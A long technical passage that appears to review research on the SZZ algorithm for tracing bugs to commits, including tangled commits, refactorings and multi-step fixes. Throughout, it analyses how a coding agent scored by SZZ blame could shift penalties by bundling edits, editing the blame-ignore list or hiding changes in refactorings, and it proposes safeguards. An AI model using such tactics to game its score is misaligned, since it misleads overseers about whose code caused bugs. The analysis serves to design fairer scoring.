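Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects, all linked to a bug report or another request. They counted a commit as tangled only if they were certain it did more than one job. Some commit messages made this clear, such as one that ended "Also contains some formatting and cleanup."

Herzig and Zeller found that between 7% and 20% of the bug fixes in each project were tangled, and that 73% of all tangled commits mixed just two tasks. The tangling rates are lower bounds because, of 3,047 bug fixes, they judged 298 to be tangled and 251 to have a single purpose, but couldn't classify the other 2,498. More than half of the fixes they could classify were tangled, but that share is probably not typical, since a fix is easier to classify when its message mentions extra work.

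For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) recruited researchers and programmers to label 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits, which fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four people labelled each line as part of the fix, a test, documentation, whitespace, refactoring or an unrelated improvement, and a label counted if at least three agreed. Agreement among the labellers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

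Only 25.1% of the changed lines were part of the bug fix. That sounds worse for SZZ than it is, because 39.6% were tests, which a tool can mostly recognise from the file's location. In the *production code*, the code that users actually run, the picture was different:

| Label in production code | Share of changed lines |
|---|---|
| Part of the bug fix | 49.2% |
| Documentation | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 7.4% |
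| Refactoring | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.6% |
| No agreement, though at least one person chose "bug fix" | 14.3% |
| No agreement, and nobody chose "bug fix" | 3.1% |

A few big commits pull the first figure down. In the median commit, 75% of the changed production lines belonged to the fix.

Most of the rest is documentation and whitespace, which AG-SZZ and its successors already try to ignore. The shop's tangled fix contains rarer changes that those filters can't catch. People agreed on finding an unrelated improvement to production code in only 2.9% of commits, and a refactoring in 7.8%.

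The uncertain lines could change this substantially. Herbold and colleagues estimate that a single labeller mislabels about 9% of production lines by accident. If such accidents were the only problem, two of the four labellers would get the same line wrong about 4% of the time. The labellers actually disagreed several times more often, mostly about whether a line belonged to the fix or was a refactoring or other improvement.

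For this reason, the estimates of the damage span wide ranges. Herbold and colleagues estimate that even if SZZ skips tests, comments, whitespace and the refactorings a tool can detect, unrelated lines still put a bug label on the wrong file for 3% to 23% of bugs. For a further 5% to 24%, unrelated lines may add commits that didn't cause the bug to the list of bug-inducing ones. The low figures assume that every disputed line was part of the fix, and the high figures assume that none were. The study left out commits that fixed several bugs at once, so its estimates don't cover that kind of tangling.

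Developers have little reason to keep bug fixes separate from other changes. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2015), in *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, say that some changes can't sensibly be separated, as when a programmer fixes a bug by rewriting a whole function. In other cases the programmer gains nothing from separating them, because employers reward new features and urgent fixes. Under the equal-split rule, an agent that repaired its own bug would be rewarded for combining the fix with unrelated changes.

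### What tangling does to defect data

Herzig and Zeller also measured how tangling changes the number of bugs that researchers attribute to each file. They used a program to separate the changes in the commits they had judged to be tangled, then counted again. On average, the count changed for 16.6% of source files. Between 6% and 50% of the files in lists of the most bug-prone files no longer belonged there.

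In the 2015 paper, Herzig and colleagues trained prediction models on both sets of counts. Models that only predicted whether a file had ever had a bug did about equally well on either set. Models that ranked files by their number of bugs did better on the separated data, with a median improvement of 16.4% (range 5% to 200%). These models were also tested on the separated data, so part of the gain may come from those counts being easier to predict rather than more accurate.

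The yes-or-no models were unaffected because most files with a wrong count still had at least one real bug. Between 1.5% and 7.1% of the files with bugs lost all of them after the recount. This explanation doesn't apply to penalties, because a commit in a reward system usually has no other real bug that would justify the penalty. C's only link to any bug is the currency line in F, so one unrelated edit changes its score from 1 to −1 under the "latest" rule.

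### Separating the changes automatically

The obvious correction is to split F into its three parts, which researchers call *untangling*, and run blame only on the part that repairs the price.

Herzig and Zeller's program starts by putting each added or deleted method call or definition in its own group. It then scores how likely each pair of groups is to belong together, based on the distance between the changes, whether they use the same variables, how the methods call each other, and how often the files have changed together. The program merges the highest-scoring pair and repeats this until it reaches the right number of groups.

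The test combined commits that were each known to have a single purpose. The program put about 80% of the changes in the right group when there were two tasks, and 58% when there were four. It was told how many groups to make, which made the job easier. It also couldn't identify which group was the bug fix, so the bug counts are based on the assumption that the fix was the smallest group.

Neither clue helps much in the shop example. The three edits to F are adjacent and equally small. The new logging line and the new return line both use `price` and `discount`, so a tool that relies on shared variables may well keep them together. Blame would then return A and B, and B would score 0 under the equal split.

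Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015), in *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, objected to the artificially combined test cases and to the assumption that the number of groups was known. They thought that only a commit's author could say how to divide it. Their tool recorded each edit as the programmer made it, then grouped edits mostly by how close in time they were, how many other edits came between them, and whether they changed the same class. Seven developers used it for two weeks and corrected its suggestions. Its mean accuracy was 75%, and its median was 91%.

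A coding agent's session log could supply the same kind of timing data, which Git doesn't record. But the developers who made the corrections in that study had no stake in the outcome, whereas an agent that SZZ can penalise has an interest in which lines count as part of the fix.

### How well coding agents untangle commits

In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether agents could split mixed commits. They took 800 sequences of two to eight consecutive commits from ten well-known Python projects. Each sequence had a single author and no gap longer than two days between commits. They squashed each sequence into one change and asked an agent to divide it up again. The agent could see the earlier code but not the commit history.

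They scored the result by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the agent's grouping matches the developer's and around 0 for a random one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.46, GLM-5 0.43, MiniMax-M2.5 0.31 and Kimi K2.5 0.29. Making one commit per file scored 0.34, better than two of the four agents. Common mistakes were grouping unrelated changes in the same file and attaching a test or helper function to the nearest change.

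Real changes were much harder to separate than artificial ones. A simple untangling program scored 0.33 higher on commits that Lin and colleagues had combined from unrelated work than on real changes, even though they told it the number of commits in both cases. Older results on artificially combined commits therefore look optimistic.

But a low score doesn't always mean a bad split, because there is often more than one sensible way to divide a change. Lin and colleagues also removed one proposed commit at a time and reran the tests. Ideally, a test should fail only when one particular commit is missing. In the 151 cases where this check was possible, 91.7% of the failures for GPT-5.4's commits met that standard, compared with 92.2% for the developers' own. Neither measure directly shows how often an agent would separate the lines of a bug fix from everything else, which is what SZZ needs.

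The benchmark also wouldn't allow an agent to untangle F. The task is to group *hunks*, which are unbroken blocks of changed lines, and F's three rewritten lines form a single hunk that mixes the fix with unrelated changes. Such hunks are uncommon in the benchmark, where 97.7% of hunks came entirely from one original commit. But a hunk-based tool would leave in an unrelated edit to the line next to the bug.

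*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to split large patches written by agents into commits so that the code still runs after each one. An agent proposes an ordered list of commits, and a program applies them one by one, checking that the project's tests can at least be loaded. If they can't, the program tries another order, then gets a new plan from the agent, and finally merges neighbouring commits until the code runs. This worked for all 131 patches tested, with a median of eight commits each. Four other methods succeeded for 63% to 79% of the histories they produced.

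This is more useful for a tangled bug-inducing commit than for a tangled fix. If each piece of B leaves the code runnable, Git's *bisect* command can find the piece that makes a test start failing. A test that the price never drops below zero would pass before the discount line and fail after it, so *bisect* would identify the discount, not the shipping function or the label, as the source of the bug.

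Jiang and colleagues tried this on 453 agent-written patches that had broken a test, and gave the results to other agents to help them repair the bugs. The share of successful repair attempts rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Of four more models tested on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. These modest gains measure how useful the information was for repairs, not how often the search found the right piece. The method also needs a test that passed before the patch. When it has to merge pieces to keep the code running, changes that didn't cause the bug end up back in the same commit as the one that did.

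### Tracing only the lines that matter

SZZ needs only the lines of the fix that repaired the bug, not a full untangling, and running the program can sometimes identify those lines. Herzig and Zeller cite an experiment by Dallmeier, who cut down bug fixes from two projects to the changes needed to make the tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements were needed. In the shop example, undoing the logging and currency edits leaves the price at 80, while undoing the edit to the return line brings back −1900. Only the return line then has to be traced, and blame returns B. This method requires a test that fails without the repair.

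Where there is no such test, a language model can judge relevance from the text. *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for security bugs. The system reads the bug's public description and the fix, then writes a short explanation of the cause. It works out the purpose of each hunk, drops those unrelated to the cause, and chooses individual lines from the rest. In one example, a fix to the Apache Syncope identity-management software had eight hunks across five files. The system kept one hunk and traced one line, which led to the commit human annotators also named.

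Cao and colleagues ran the system with and without this step on three sets of security fixes.

| Data set | Precision / recall with line selection | Precision / recall without it |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ (100 fixes) | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.75 |
| Java (69 fixes) | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.48 |
| Java, another set (100 fixes) | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.42 |

Selecting lines removed a lot of false blame in one set, some in another and almost none in the third. It didn't reduce recall, so the better precision didn't come just from naming fewer commits. (The paper's printed formulas swap precision and recall, but the scores fit the usual definitions.)

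If a filter like this wrongly keeps the logging line because it mentions the discount, B shares the blame with A and scores 0 under the equal split. Wrongly dropping the return line is much worse, because B is then no longer on the list and scores 1, while whoever wrote the remaining lines takes the whole penalty.

In practice, ignoring lines marked as refactoring risks dropping part of the real fix. Rosa and colleagues mention a later version of RA-SZZ that uses the tool RefactoringMiner to decide which lines to ignore. Herbold and colleagues checked 23,682 lines that an early release of RefactoringMiner had marked as refactoring, and found that their labellers had agreed that 21.6% were part of the bug fix.

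Ranking the lines is safer than deleting them. If a model gives the return line 90% of the weight and the other two lines 5% each, and the rule divides the blame accordingly, B scores 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, and Ana and Ben score 0.9 each. A moderate mistake in the weights changes the scores a little instead of flipping them. But if the model reads the commit message, whoever writes the fix has some influence over the weights. Describing the currency edit as part of the repair could raise its weight, so the bug report and a test are better evidence.

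Even a perfect choice of lines only gives SZZ a starting point. On the third data set, about two-thirds of the commits that Cao and colleagues' full system blamed were the wrong ones. On the C and C++ fixes, they kept the line selection but replaced the step-by-step search through the history with a rule that always picks the earliest commit to change the line. F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.48, far more than it fell when they traced every line of the fix.

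## What happens when the faulty line is reformatted, moved or refactored before the fix?

In the pricing example, suppose Ben makes one more commit before anyone notices the bug. He finds "price" a confusing name for a number that isn't what the customer pays, so in commit E he renames it to "amount" throughout the function. Then the customer complains, and F repairs the return line by dividing by 100, as before. Just before the repair, blame gives this:

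```
E  Ben     def final_price(amount, discount):
E  Ben         log("pricing", amount)
C  Ben         currency = "EUR"
E  Ben         return amount - amount * discount
```

F deletes only the return line, so SZZ blames only E, Ben's rename. Under the shop's reward rule, E scores −1 and the agent's commit B scores 1, although E didn't change any price.

Blame returns the wrong commit here because it compares text. It starts from the newest version of a file and compares it with the parent. If a line is the same in both, blame moves on to the parent and repeats. If the line differs, even by one letter, blame stops and reports the newer commit. It therefore reports E, the last commit to change the return line, although the formula on that line dates from B. Running blame again on the same line in E's parent still returns B.

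It is hard to know when to take that extra step. SZZ Unleashed, which always takes two extra steps by default, had the highest recall (0.77) but also the lowest precision (0.52) of the nine configurations that Higo and colleagues tested.

Real projects contain many commits like E. *A Framework for Evaluating the Results of the SZZ Approach* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) used bug reports from ten Apache projects in which the developers had noted the earliest version with the bug. A commit made after that version's release is too late to have caused the bug. R-SZZ always picks the latest candidate, and for 24% to 50% of bugs, depending on the project, that commit was too late. For B-SZZ the range was 0% to 9%, but the comparison is unfair to R-SZZ because a bug counted as an error only if every candidate was too late, and B-SZZ usually returns several.

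Those late commits include edits of all kinds, not just renames. Even a *revert*, a commit that restores an earlier version of the code, can make SZZ blame the wrong commit. In the project *xkb-switch*, a developer recorded which commit had caused a bug, but blame returned a later revert. Rosa and colleagues found that one more blame step led to the right commit.

### Whitespace, layout and comments

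Kim and colleagues published the first correction, AG-SZZ, in 2006. In their example, one programmer writes `if (report == null) {` where the condition should use `!=`, a second moves the opening bracket to its own line, and a third fixes the condition. The 2005 algorithm blames the second programmer's commit, which only changed the layout. AG-SZZ ignores the layout change and blames the first programmer's commit.

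On two Java projects, ignoring layout changes removed 18% to 25% of the commits that the old algorithm had named. The old algorithm had missed about 13% to 14% of the commits in the new results. Ignoring comments and blank lines removed 14% to 20%. Kim and colleagues calculated these figures by treating the new results as correct, so they show how much the filter changes the output, and only indirectly whether the output improves.

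Git's blame has a similar option, `-w`, which ignores spaces when it compares lines. It doesn't help if a formatting tool splits a long line into two, because neither half matches the original.

In some languages, ignoring spaces can also hide the commit that introduced a bug. Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to an `if`, so a commit that only indents the return line four more spaces can stop some customers from getting a price. With `-w`, blame skips that commit and returns the earlier one, where the line worked. It is safer to use a *parser*, the part of a language's software that reads source code, to check whether the program has the same structure before and after the commit.

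None of this helps Ben, because renaming a variable changes more than spacing or comments. When Kim and colleagues had two people check the fixes by hand, renamed variables were the most common unrelated edits that remained. In one case, a programmer had corrected the spelling of `remaingFiles`. Kim and colleagues thought renames would be hard to detect automatically without a deeper analysis of the program.

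### Moved and copied lines

Suppose Ben had moved the pricing function just by renaming its file, without renaming anything in the function. Git's blame would automatically follow the lines to the old file. But the Apache projects in the 2017 study used Subversion, an older system. Da Costa and colleagues traced one bug in the data-processing tool Pig to two commits that had only renamed files or directories, because the search couldn't follow the lines back any further.

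For smaller moves, `git blame -M` looks for lines that have moved within a file, and `-C` also looks in other files that the same commit changed. To avoid matching trivial lines, Git requires a minimum number of letters and digits, by default 20 for `-M` and 40 for `-C`. The faulty return line has 24. If Ben moves just that line within the file, `-M` can trace it back to B. If he moves it to another file, it is too short for `-C` to match, so Git attributes the line to Ben's commit.

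Following copies can also lead to the wrong commit. Suppose Ana had written the formula `price - price * discount` for a part of the shop where discounts are fractions, and the agent copied it into the pricing function, where they are percentages. Ana's line is correct where she put it, and the agent introduced the bug by copying it, but a search that follows copies returns Ana's commit.

In SZZBench, Higo and colleagues distinguish the *origin*, the commit that first wrote a copied line, from the *direct* bug-inducing commit, which brought the fault into the code that the fix repairs. Each scenario specifies which one counts. A penalty should normally go to the direct one. Moves and copies look different in the history because only a moved line disappears from its old place. The scoring rule could therefore follow moves back to the original author and stop at copies.

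### Lists of commits to skip

Sometimes a team already knows that a commit shouldn't be blamed, for example because it reformatted the whole project. `git blame` can skip commits that the user names or lists in a file. Many projects keep such a file in the repository, usually as `.git-blame-ignore-revs`. If the shop lists E, `git blame` ignores the rename, matches the return line to its earlier version and returns B.

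Skipping a commit works for any kind of change and in any programming language, but someone has to judge the commit as a whole. If E had also changed the formula, skipping it would also keep that change from being blamed. Added lines are a worse problem. A line that first appears in a skipped commit has no earlier version, so Git may attribute it to whoever last changed a nearby line, even though they didn't write it. Git can mark the lines it has reassigned, but an SZZ tool has to turn the marking on and take account of it.

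If the list is an ordinary file in the repository, an agent that can edit the repository can also edit the list, which affects its score. Each edit is a commit with an author and a date, so it is easy to find. The simplest solution is to score with a list that the agent can't change. A program can also check each reformatting commit on the list by running the same formatting tool on the parent commit and comparing the result with the listed commit. Any difference is an edit that the tool didn't make.

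### Merges and copied branches

Da Costa and colleagues built MA-SZZ because their version of AG-SZZ kept blaming commits that didn't change the source code, such as branch copies and merges.

One worked example is a cinema program. The first commit lets a customer watch a film if `age > 18`, which wrongly excludes 18-year-olds. The second adds a comment and a discount that is too small. The third only copies the code to another branch, and the fourth fixes both mistakes. B-SZZ traces the comment as well as the faulty lines. AG-SZZ ignores the comment but blames the third commit. MA-SZZ correctly returns the first and second commits.

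AG-SZZ fails on the third commit because it uses the differences between versions to link lines in its annotation graph. A copy has no differences, so the graph has no links and the search stops there. MA-SZZ adds the missing links from every line in the copy to the same line in the previous version.

This repair matters less in Git, which most projects now use. Creating a branch in Git doesn't create a commit, and blame already passes through a merge if the line is the same in one of the merged versions. When blame returns a merge commit, somebody has usually edited the line during the merge, often to resolve a conflict between two people's changes. Such an edit can introduce a bug, and a filter that discards all merges would miss it. On SZZBench's histories, which are all in Git, AG-SZZ and MA-SZZ each pass 161 of 279 scenarios, with almost identical precision (0.780 and 0.783).

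MA-SZZ still couldn't trace code back past the start of a project's recorded history. ActiveMQ, a messaging system, had moved from CVS to Subversion, and MA-SZZ blamed 74 bugs on the commit that imported the old code. A total that high could mean that one commit was disastrous, but it more likely means that the search reached the start of the recorded history. If an agent had carried out the import, it would have been penalized for bugs that other people had introduced over several years.

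### Detecting refactorings

Neto, da Costa and Kulesza (2018), in *The Impact of Refactoring Changes on the SZZ Algorithm*, built RA-SZZ to deal with commits like Ben's. It runs in three stages:

1. A detection tool called RefDiff compares each version of a file with the one before. For each refactoring it finds, RA-SZZ stores the type, the file and the range of lines.
2. RA-SZZ drops any deleted line of the fix that falls within one of those ranges, and traces the rest.
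3. If the search reaches a commit that refactored the line, RA-SZZ works out where the line was before, or what it said, and continues from there. It repeats this until it reaches a commit that did something else.

In HBase, a database, MA-SZZ blamed a commit that renamed the class `HStore` to `Store`. RA-SZZ traced the history under the old name through 96 more revisions, reached a commit that moved the class, and went back another 16 revisions before it stopped.

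Neto and colleagues ran RA-SZZ on 64,855 bug-fixing changes from the same ten Apache projects. Refactorings made up 6.5% of the lines that MA-SZZ had flagged as bug-inducing, ranging from 2.5% to 11.2% across projects. This is the closest available estimate of how often SZZ makes the same mistake as with E. It is a lower bound because RefDiff recognises only 13 types of refactoring. Refactorings also made up 19.9% of the lines deleted or modified in the fixes themselves.

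Overall, RA-SZZ flagged 20.8% fewer lines than MA-SZZ. Neto and colleagues count the difference as false positives removed, but they assumed that refactorings don't cause bugs and had no independent list of bug-introducing commits to check against.

RA-SZZ also could trace only 41% of the refactored lines further back. Neto and colleagues examined 365 of the lines it couldn't trace and found that about half had no earlier version, for example because the refactoring had added a parameter. The other 48% had been changed without altering the program's behaviour, and RA-SZZ should have traced them. Some had gone through several refactorings at once, and others had a loop rewritten in a newer style. In one case, RefDiff detected that a method had moved but not that a variable inside it had been renamed, so it might well have missed Ben's rename too.

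*Revisiting and Improving SZZ Implementations* (Neto, da Costa and Kulesza, 2019) switched to RefactoringMiner, which does recognise renamed variables and parameters. The low precision of this version of SZZ surprised Rosa and colleagues.

Kondo and colleagues ran RA-SZZ and MA-SZZ on the same Java fixes, which gives a better idea of what the refactoring filter adds. The filter raised precision by one percentage point but missed about one in seven of the bug-introducing commits that MA-SZZ had found. This is probably because it discards lines that were part of the repair, as Herbold and colleagues' check of RefactoringMiner suggests.

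These scores don't show whether tracing back through a rename works. Rosa and colleagues list refactoring detection as a filter on the lines of the fix, which is only the second of the three stages above. A tool that did only that would still stop at E. If refactorings account for about 6.5% of wrongly flagged lines, even a perfect filter for them would leave most of SZZ's errors.

### When the refactoring contains the bug

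A refactoring filter assumes that a commit that looks like a refactoring is harmless. Suppose B had been right all along, with a return line that divided by 100, and Ben lost the division while renaming the variable:

```
-    return price - price * discount / 100
+    return amount - amount * discount
```

A detection tool can correctly report that Ben renamed a parameter, and the range it reports can include the line. RA-SZZ would then treat the line as refactored, continue past E and blame B, even though B's code was correct. Without the filter, SZZ would correctly blame E in this case.

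| What happened | Scores without the filter | Scores if the filter skips E |
|---|---|---|
| B wrote the faulty line, and E only renamed the variable | B 1, E −1 (wrong) | B −1, E 1 (right) |
| B wrote a correct line, and E broke it while renaming | B 1, E −1 (right) | B −1, E 1 (wrong) |

The scores are the same in both rows, so the filter's setting only determines which of the two mistakes it makes. A test can distinguish the two histories. With a price of 100 and a discount of 20, the function returns −1900 after E in both histories, but before E it returns −1900 in the first and 80 in the second.

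If there is no test, a program can apply only Ben's rename to the parent commit and compare the result with E. In the first history, the two are identical. In the second, they differ by the missing `/ 100`, which the scoring rule can treat as an ordinary edit by Ben. This method exempts only the text changed by the rename from blame, whereas RA-SZZ exempts a whole range of lines.

Both mistakes occur in real projects. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs (2020)* reports a manual check of refactorings that SZZ had linked to later bug fixes. In 147 cases the refactoring led to the fix, because it contained the bug, started a chain of further changes or had to be undone. Of the 237 cases where it didn't, the bug was older than the refactoring in 68, so SZZ had blamed a commit like Ben's for somebody else's bug. In another 74, the commit had introduced the bug, but in lines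 that the refactoring didn't touch. SZZ was right to blame those 74 commits, and a filter that excluded every commit containing a refactoring would have missed them.

Commits that mix refactoring with other changes deserve particular suspicion. *The buggy side of code refactoring (2018)*, a study of 20,689 refactorings in five Java projects, found that code developers had refactored alongside other changes was more prone to bugs than code they had only refactored. Neto and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 1% of refactoring attempts were defective, but that figure doesn't cover the other changes in a mixed commit.

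The two mistakes let a coding agent influence its score in different ways. Without a filter, the agent can't pass its own bug to Ben by renaming a variable on its own faulty line, because blame would then return the agent's newer commit. The rename would still raise the agent's total under the shop's rule from −1 to 0, with B scoring 1 and the rename −1, because the rename earns its own point for being merged. Scoring each task instead of each commit removes that gain. The blame moves to another author only if somebody else changes the line last, which people often do for good reasons.

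A filter gives the agent more control, because the agent decides what else goes into a commit that a tool will recognise as a refactoring. If the agent had made the second version of E, the filter would have shifted the penalty to whoever wrote the correct line. The lost division would still be visible in E's diff, and replaying the rename would expose it.

An unfiltered rule also discourages useful work. An agent that tidies old code becomes the last author of every line it changes, so it risks being blamed for existing bugs that nobody has found yet, a risk it could avoid by leaving the code alone.

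### Tracing tokens instead of lines

Blame attributes whole lines, so it reassigned the entire return line to Ben even though his rename changed only two words on it. A finer method traces *tokens*, the words, numbers and symbols that make up a program. The tool cregit rewrites a project's history so that each token has its own line and ordinary blame can trace it. On the return line, `amount` would belong to Ben, while `return`, the minus sign, the multiplication sign and `discount` would keep their earlier authors.

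Token-level tracing doesn't need a list of refactoring types. Layout changes don't affect it, because reformatting leaves the tokens the same. It can also trace one line to two commits. In one SZZBench scenario, two commits each added half of a faulty condition, and a single fix repaired both halves. Line-level blame finds only the second commit, while token-level blame finds both.

Higo and colleagues ran B-SZZ on all 279 scenarios, once with tokens and once with lines. It passed 164 scenarios with tokens and 156 with lines, including 31 that passed only with tokens and 23 that passed only with lines. Eight of those 31 have edits between the bug and the fix, where formatting-only changes no longer interfere.

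Nine of the scenarios have a refactoring, move or rename after the bug is introduced. Token-level tracing passes six of them, and no other configuration passes more than three. That is a clear advantage, but nine scenarios is a small sample, and RA-SZZ wasn't tested. Token-level tracing does worse on histories with branches and merges, passing 19 of 30 scenarios, compared with 22 or 23 for PyDriller and the line-based rules from Rosa and colleagues' tool.

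Fixes that only insert tokens account for 14 of the 23 lost scenarios. If a fix changes `return locked;` to `return !locked;`, line-level SZZ treats the old line as deleted and can trace it. Token-level SZZ has nothing to trace, because the fix only adds an exclamation mark. Overall, token-level B-SZZ returns no commit in 63 scenarios, compared with 18 for the line-level version. Its precision is higher (0.84 against 0.76), but its recall is lower (0.64 against 0.67).

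The same trade-off applies to the pricing bug. F adds `/` and `100` to the return line and deletes nothing, so token-level SZZ returns no candidate. Ben keeps his point, but the agent also keeps its own. If the agent had written a plus sign where a minus belonged, the fix would have replaced that one token, and token-level SZZ would have traced it to B despite the rename.

Falling back to line-level blame when a fix deletes no tokens would make E the culprit again. Tracing the token just before the insertion would work better here, because `/ 100` comes right after `discount`, which B wrote. But an insertion can be next to code unrelated to the bug, so the preceding token is only a guess at where the fault lies.

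### How often coding agents refactor

These cases matter more because coding agents refactor often. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by coding agents in 1,613 Java projects. RefactoringMiner found at least one refactoring in 5,789 of them, or 39%. About nine in ten of the commits came from OpenAI's Codex, so the results are weak evidence about other agents.

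Horikawa and colleagues classed 3,907 commits, 26.1% of the total, as explicitly aimed at refactoring. A commit qualified if RefactoringMiner found a refactoring in it and its message matched one of 87 patterns. Some patterns are very broad, such as those that match any word starting with "fix", "add" or "chang". A commit with the message "Fix discount" would count as explicit refactoring if it also renamed a variable. The 26.1% probably includes many commits whose main purpose was something else.

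Agent commits whose messages didn't match a refactoring pattern contained 36.6% of all the refactorings. Horikawa and colleagues take this as a sign of tangled commits, which mix refactoring with other changes. But the figure is only an indirect measure of mixing, because it leaves out mixed commits whose messages matched a pattern and includes any pure refactoring whose message didn't.

Variable and parameter renames like Ben's made up 12.5% of agents' refactorings in the explicit group, compared with 6.3% of human developers' refactorings in an earlier study. The two studies covered different projects, which may explain some of the gap. Horikawa and colleagues also cite a study in which agents refactored more often than humans, at 24.9% against 14.9%.

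Large changes affect blame out of proportion to their number. Of the 136 explicit refactoring commits that moved a class, five contained 32% of those moves. One commit of that size can become the last to touch thousands of lines. Agents' patches also tend to be large. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that they were twice the size of human patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks.

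None of this is evidence that agents are trying to avoid blame. When a language model sorted the explicit refactorings by their stated purpose, 52.5% were meant to make the code easier to maintain and 28.1% to make it easier to read. Reviewers merged 87% of the pull requests that contained the commits. Most of these edits are ordinary tidying that reviewers also ask human programmers to do, and an agent that had never encountered SZZ would make them too. To suspect blame shifting, you would need something more specific than a high refactoring rate, such as a change in which lines an agent refactors after a penalty is introduced.

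## What happens when a bug or its repair is spread over several commits?

In most versions of the pricing example, one commit introduces the bug and one commit repairs it. But two changes can combine to cause a failure, and a repair may take more than one attempt. SZZ handles both cases poorly because it examines one fix at a time and, for each line the fix replaced, returns only the last commit that changed that line before the fix.

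### Bugs with more than one cause

Suppose Ana had written the whole pricing function in commit A, including the line `return price - price * discount`. The checkout form then sent a 20% discount as 0.20, so an item priced at 100 cost 80. The agent's commit B changes the form to send 20, because shop staff prefer to type whole percentages. B doesn't touch the pricing function. The same item now costs −1900, and commit F repairs Ana's line by dividing the discount by 100.

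Blame returns A, so Ana scores −1 and the agent scores 1, even though every price was right until B. If the person writing F had changed the form back instead, SZZ would have returned B. An agent assigned to repair this bug could therefore choose between two sound repairs, one of which would leave its score two points lower than the other. We can't infer its motive from the choice alone. A test that buys a discounted item at the checkout corrects the score either way, because it passes before B and fails after it.

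Lyu and colleagues describe a similar case in the Linux kernel. One commit changed a function but not its failure message, which then became wrong. When a later fix corrected the message, SZZ blamed the commit that had originally written it, although the message was accurate when it was written.

Whether Ana's commit counts as a cause is debatable, because the failure needs both her formula and the agent's form. SZZBench's rule of naming every commit necessary for the failure would arguably include her commit. That rule is sensible for understanding a bug, but if penalties were based on it, they would penalize Ana for a line that was correct when she wrote it.

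Two commits can also contribute to a bug on the same line. In one SZZBench scenario, two commits each added half of a faulty condition, and line-level blame identified only the second. If Ana and the agent had each written one half, whoever committed second would take the whole penalty.

In 61 of SZZBench's 279 histories, the correct answer has two or three bug-inducing commits. These include the 46 histories that none of the naive rules can pass, where a single fix repairs a bug with several causes. Token-level B-SZZ passes 11 of those 46, the most of the nine configurations. SZZ Unleashed passes 4 at its default setting, and none of the others passes more than one. L-SZZ and R-SZZ cannot pass any of the 46 because they return only one commit. In 35 of the 46, Higo and colleagues deliberately put one of the bug-inducing commits where blame on the deleted lines can't reach it, so choosing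 better among the candidates wouldn't help.

Bugs like these look much rarer in real projects. For the study *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (Petrulio, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022), Mozilla added a field to its bug tracker where developers name the earlier piece of work that caused a bug. The table compares the resulting data with three other datasets.

| Bug fixes | Share with more than one recorded cause |
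|---|---|
| Linux kernel (76,046) | 3.9% |
| GitHub, eight languages (1,115) | 0.2% |
| Mozilla (5,348) | 2.3% |
| Six projects that use pull requests (300) | 4.7% |

The true shares may be higher. A developer who has found one commit that plausibly caused the bug has little reason to keep looking, and Lyu and colleagues suspect that the kernel's guidelines encourage people to name just one.

### Repairs that take more than one attempt

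Now go back to the original story, in which the agent wrote the faulty return line in B. Ben is the first to see a negative total, and he stops the price from falling below zero in commit P:

`return max(0, price - price * discount)`

The item now costs 0, so P is only a partial fix, and the shop is giving its goods away. A week later somebody notices, and F adds the missing division:

`return max(0, price - price * discount / 100)`

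Just before F, blame returns P for this line, so Ben scores −1. If Ben's message was "Fix negative price", SZZ also treats P as a bug fix and traces the line that P replaced to B, so the agent scores −1 too. If the message was "Keep price at or above zero", a keyword search could miss it, and the agent would keep its full point.

Ben didn't cause the confusion about units, though he arguably deserves some blame because a price of zero is harder to notice than a negative one. Under this rule, he would have done better to leave the bug alone. The same is true of an agent that partly repairs a colleague's bug, so the penalty discourages work on bugs that are hard to fix in one go.

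The date check doesn't identify B either. If F cites the original report about negative prices, P is newer than the report, so a strict cut-off discards P and blames nobody. The 2005 algorithm would keep P and blame Ben if it classified P as a partial fix. If F cites a new report about free goods, P is older than that report, so it passes the check.

SZZ blames the wrong commit here because it treats an earlier repair like any other edit to the line. The history often links the two repair attempts, for example through the same bug number in both commit messages. A scoring rule can use that link to skip P and run blame again on P's parent, which returns B. A test that expects a price of 80 is stronger evidence, because it starts failing at B, still fails after P, and passes only after F.

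Always going back one more commit in a line's history wouldn't be enough to find the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu and colleagues studied 3,115 kernel fixes for which that commit was in the history of a replaced line but wasn't the latest one to change it. These histories contained 3.76 commits on average, and the longest had 35. The bug-introducing commit was one step before the latest in 1,272 cases, at the start of the line's history in 1,489, and somewhere in between in the other 354.

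Repairs in several steps are common. *WIA-SZZ* (Perez-Rosero, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which 22% to 32% of resolved bug reports needed a supplementary fix, and another that found 10% to 26%. In the kernel data, developers named 4,517 bug-fixing commits, 5.9% of the total, as the cause of a later bug. That figure includes both incomplete repairs and repairs that broke something new.

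Lyu and colleagues also give a real example of Ben's situation. One kernel commit introduced a bug, a second was meant to fix it but didn't, and a third fixed it. The developer who wrote the third commit named the first as the cause, but SZZ blamed the second.

### Ghost commits

In *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes*, Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh (2021) use *ghost commits* to mean bug-introducing commits that SZZ cannot link to a fix, and fixes that it cannot link to a bug-introducing commit. They measured three kinds in 14 Apache projects.

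| Kind of ghost commit | Range across projects | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes that remove no lines | 5.66% to 11.72% of fixes | 7.64% |
| Commits that only remove lines | 1.05% to 4.60% of commits | 2.68% |
| Fixes whose candidates all fail SZZ's filters | 0.35% to 14.49% of fixes | 5.46% |

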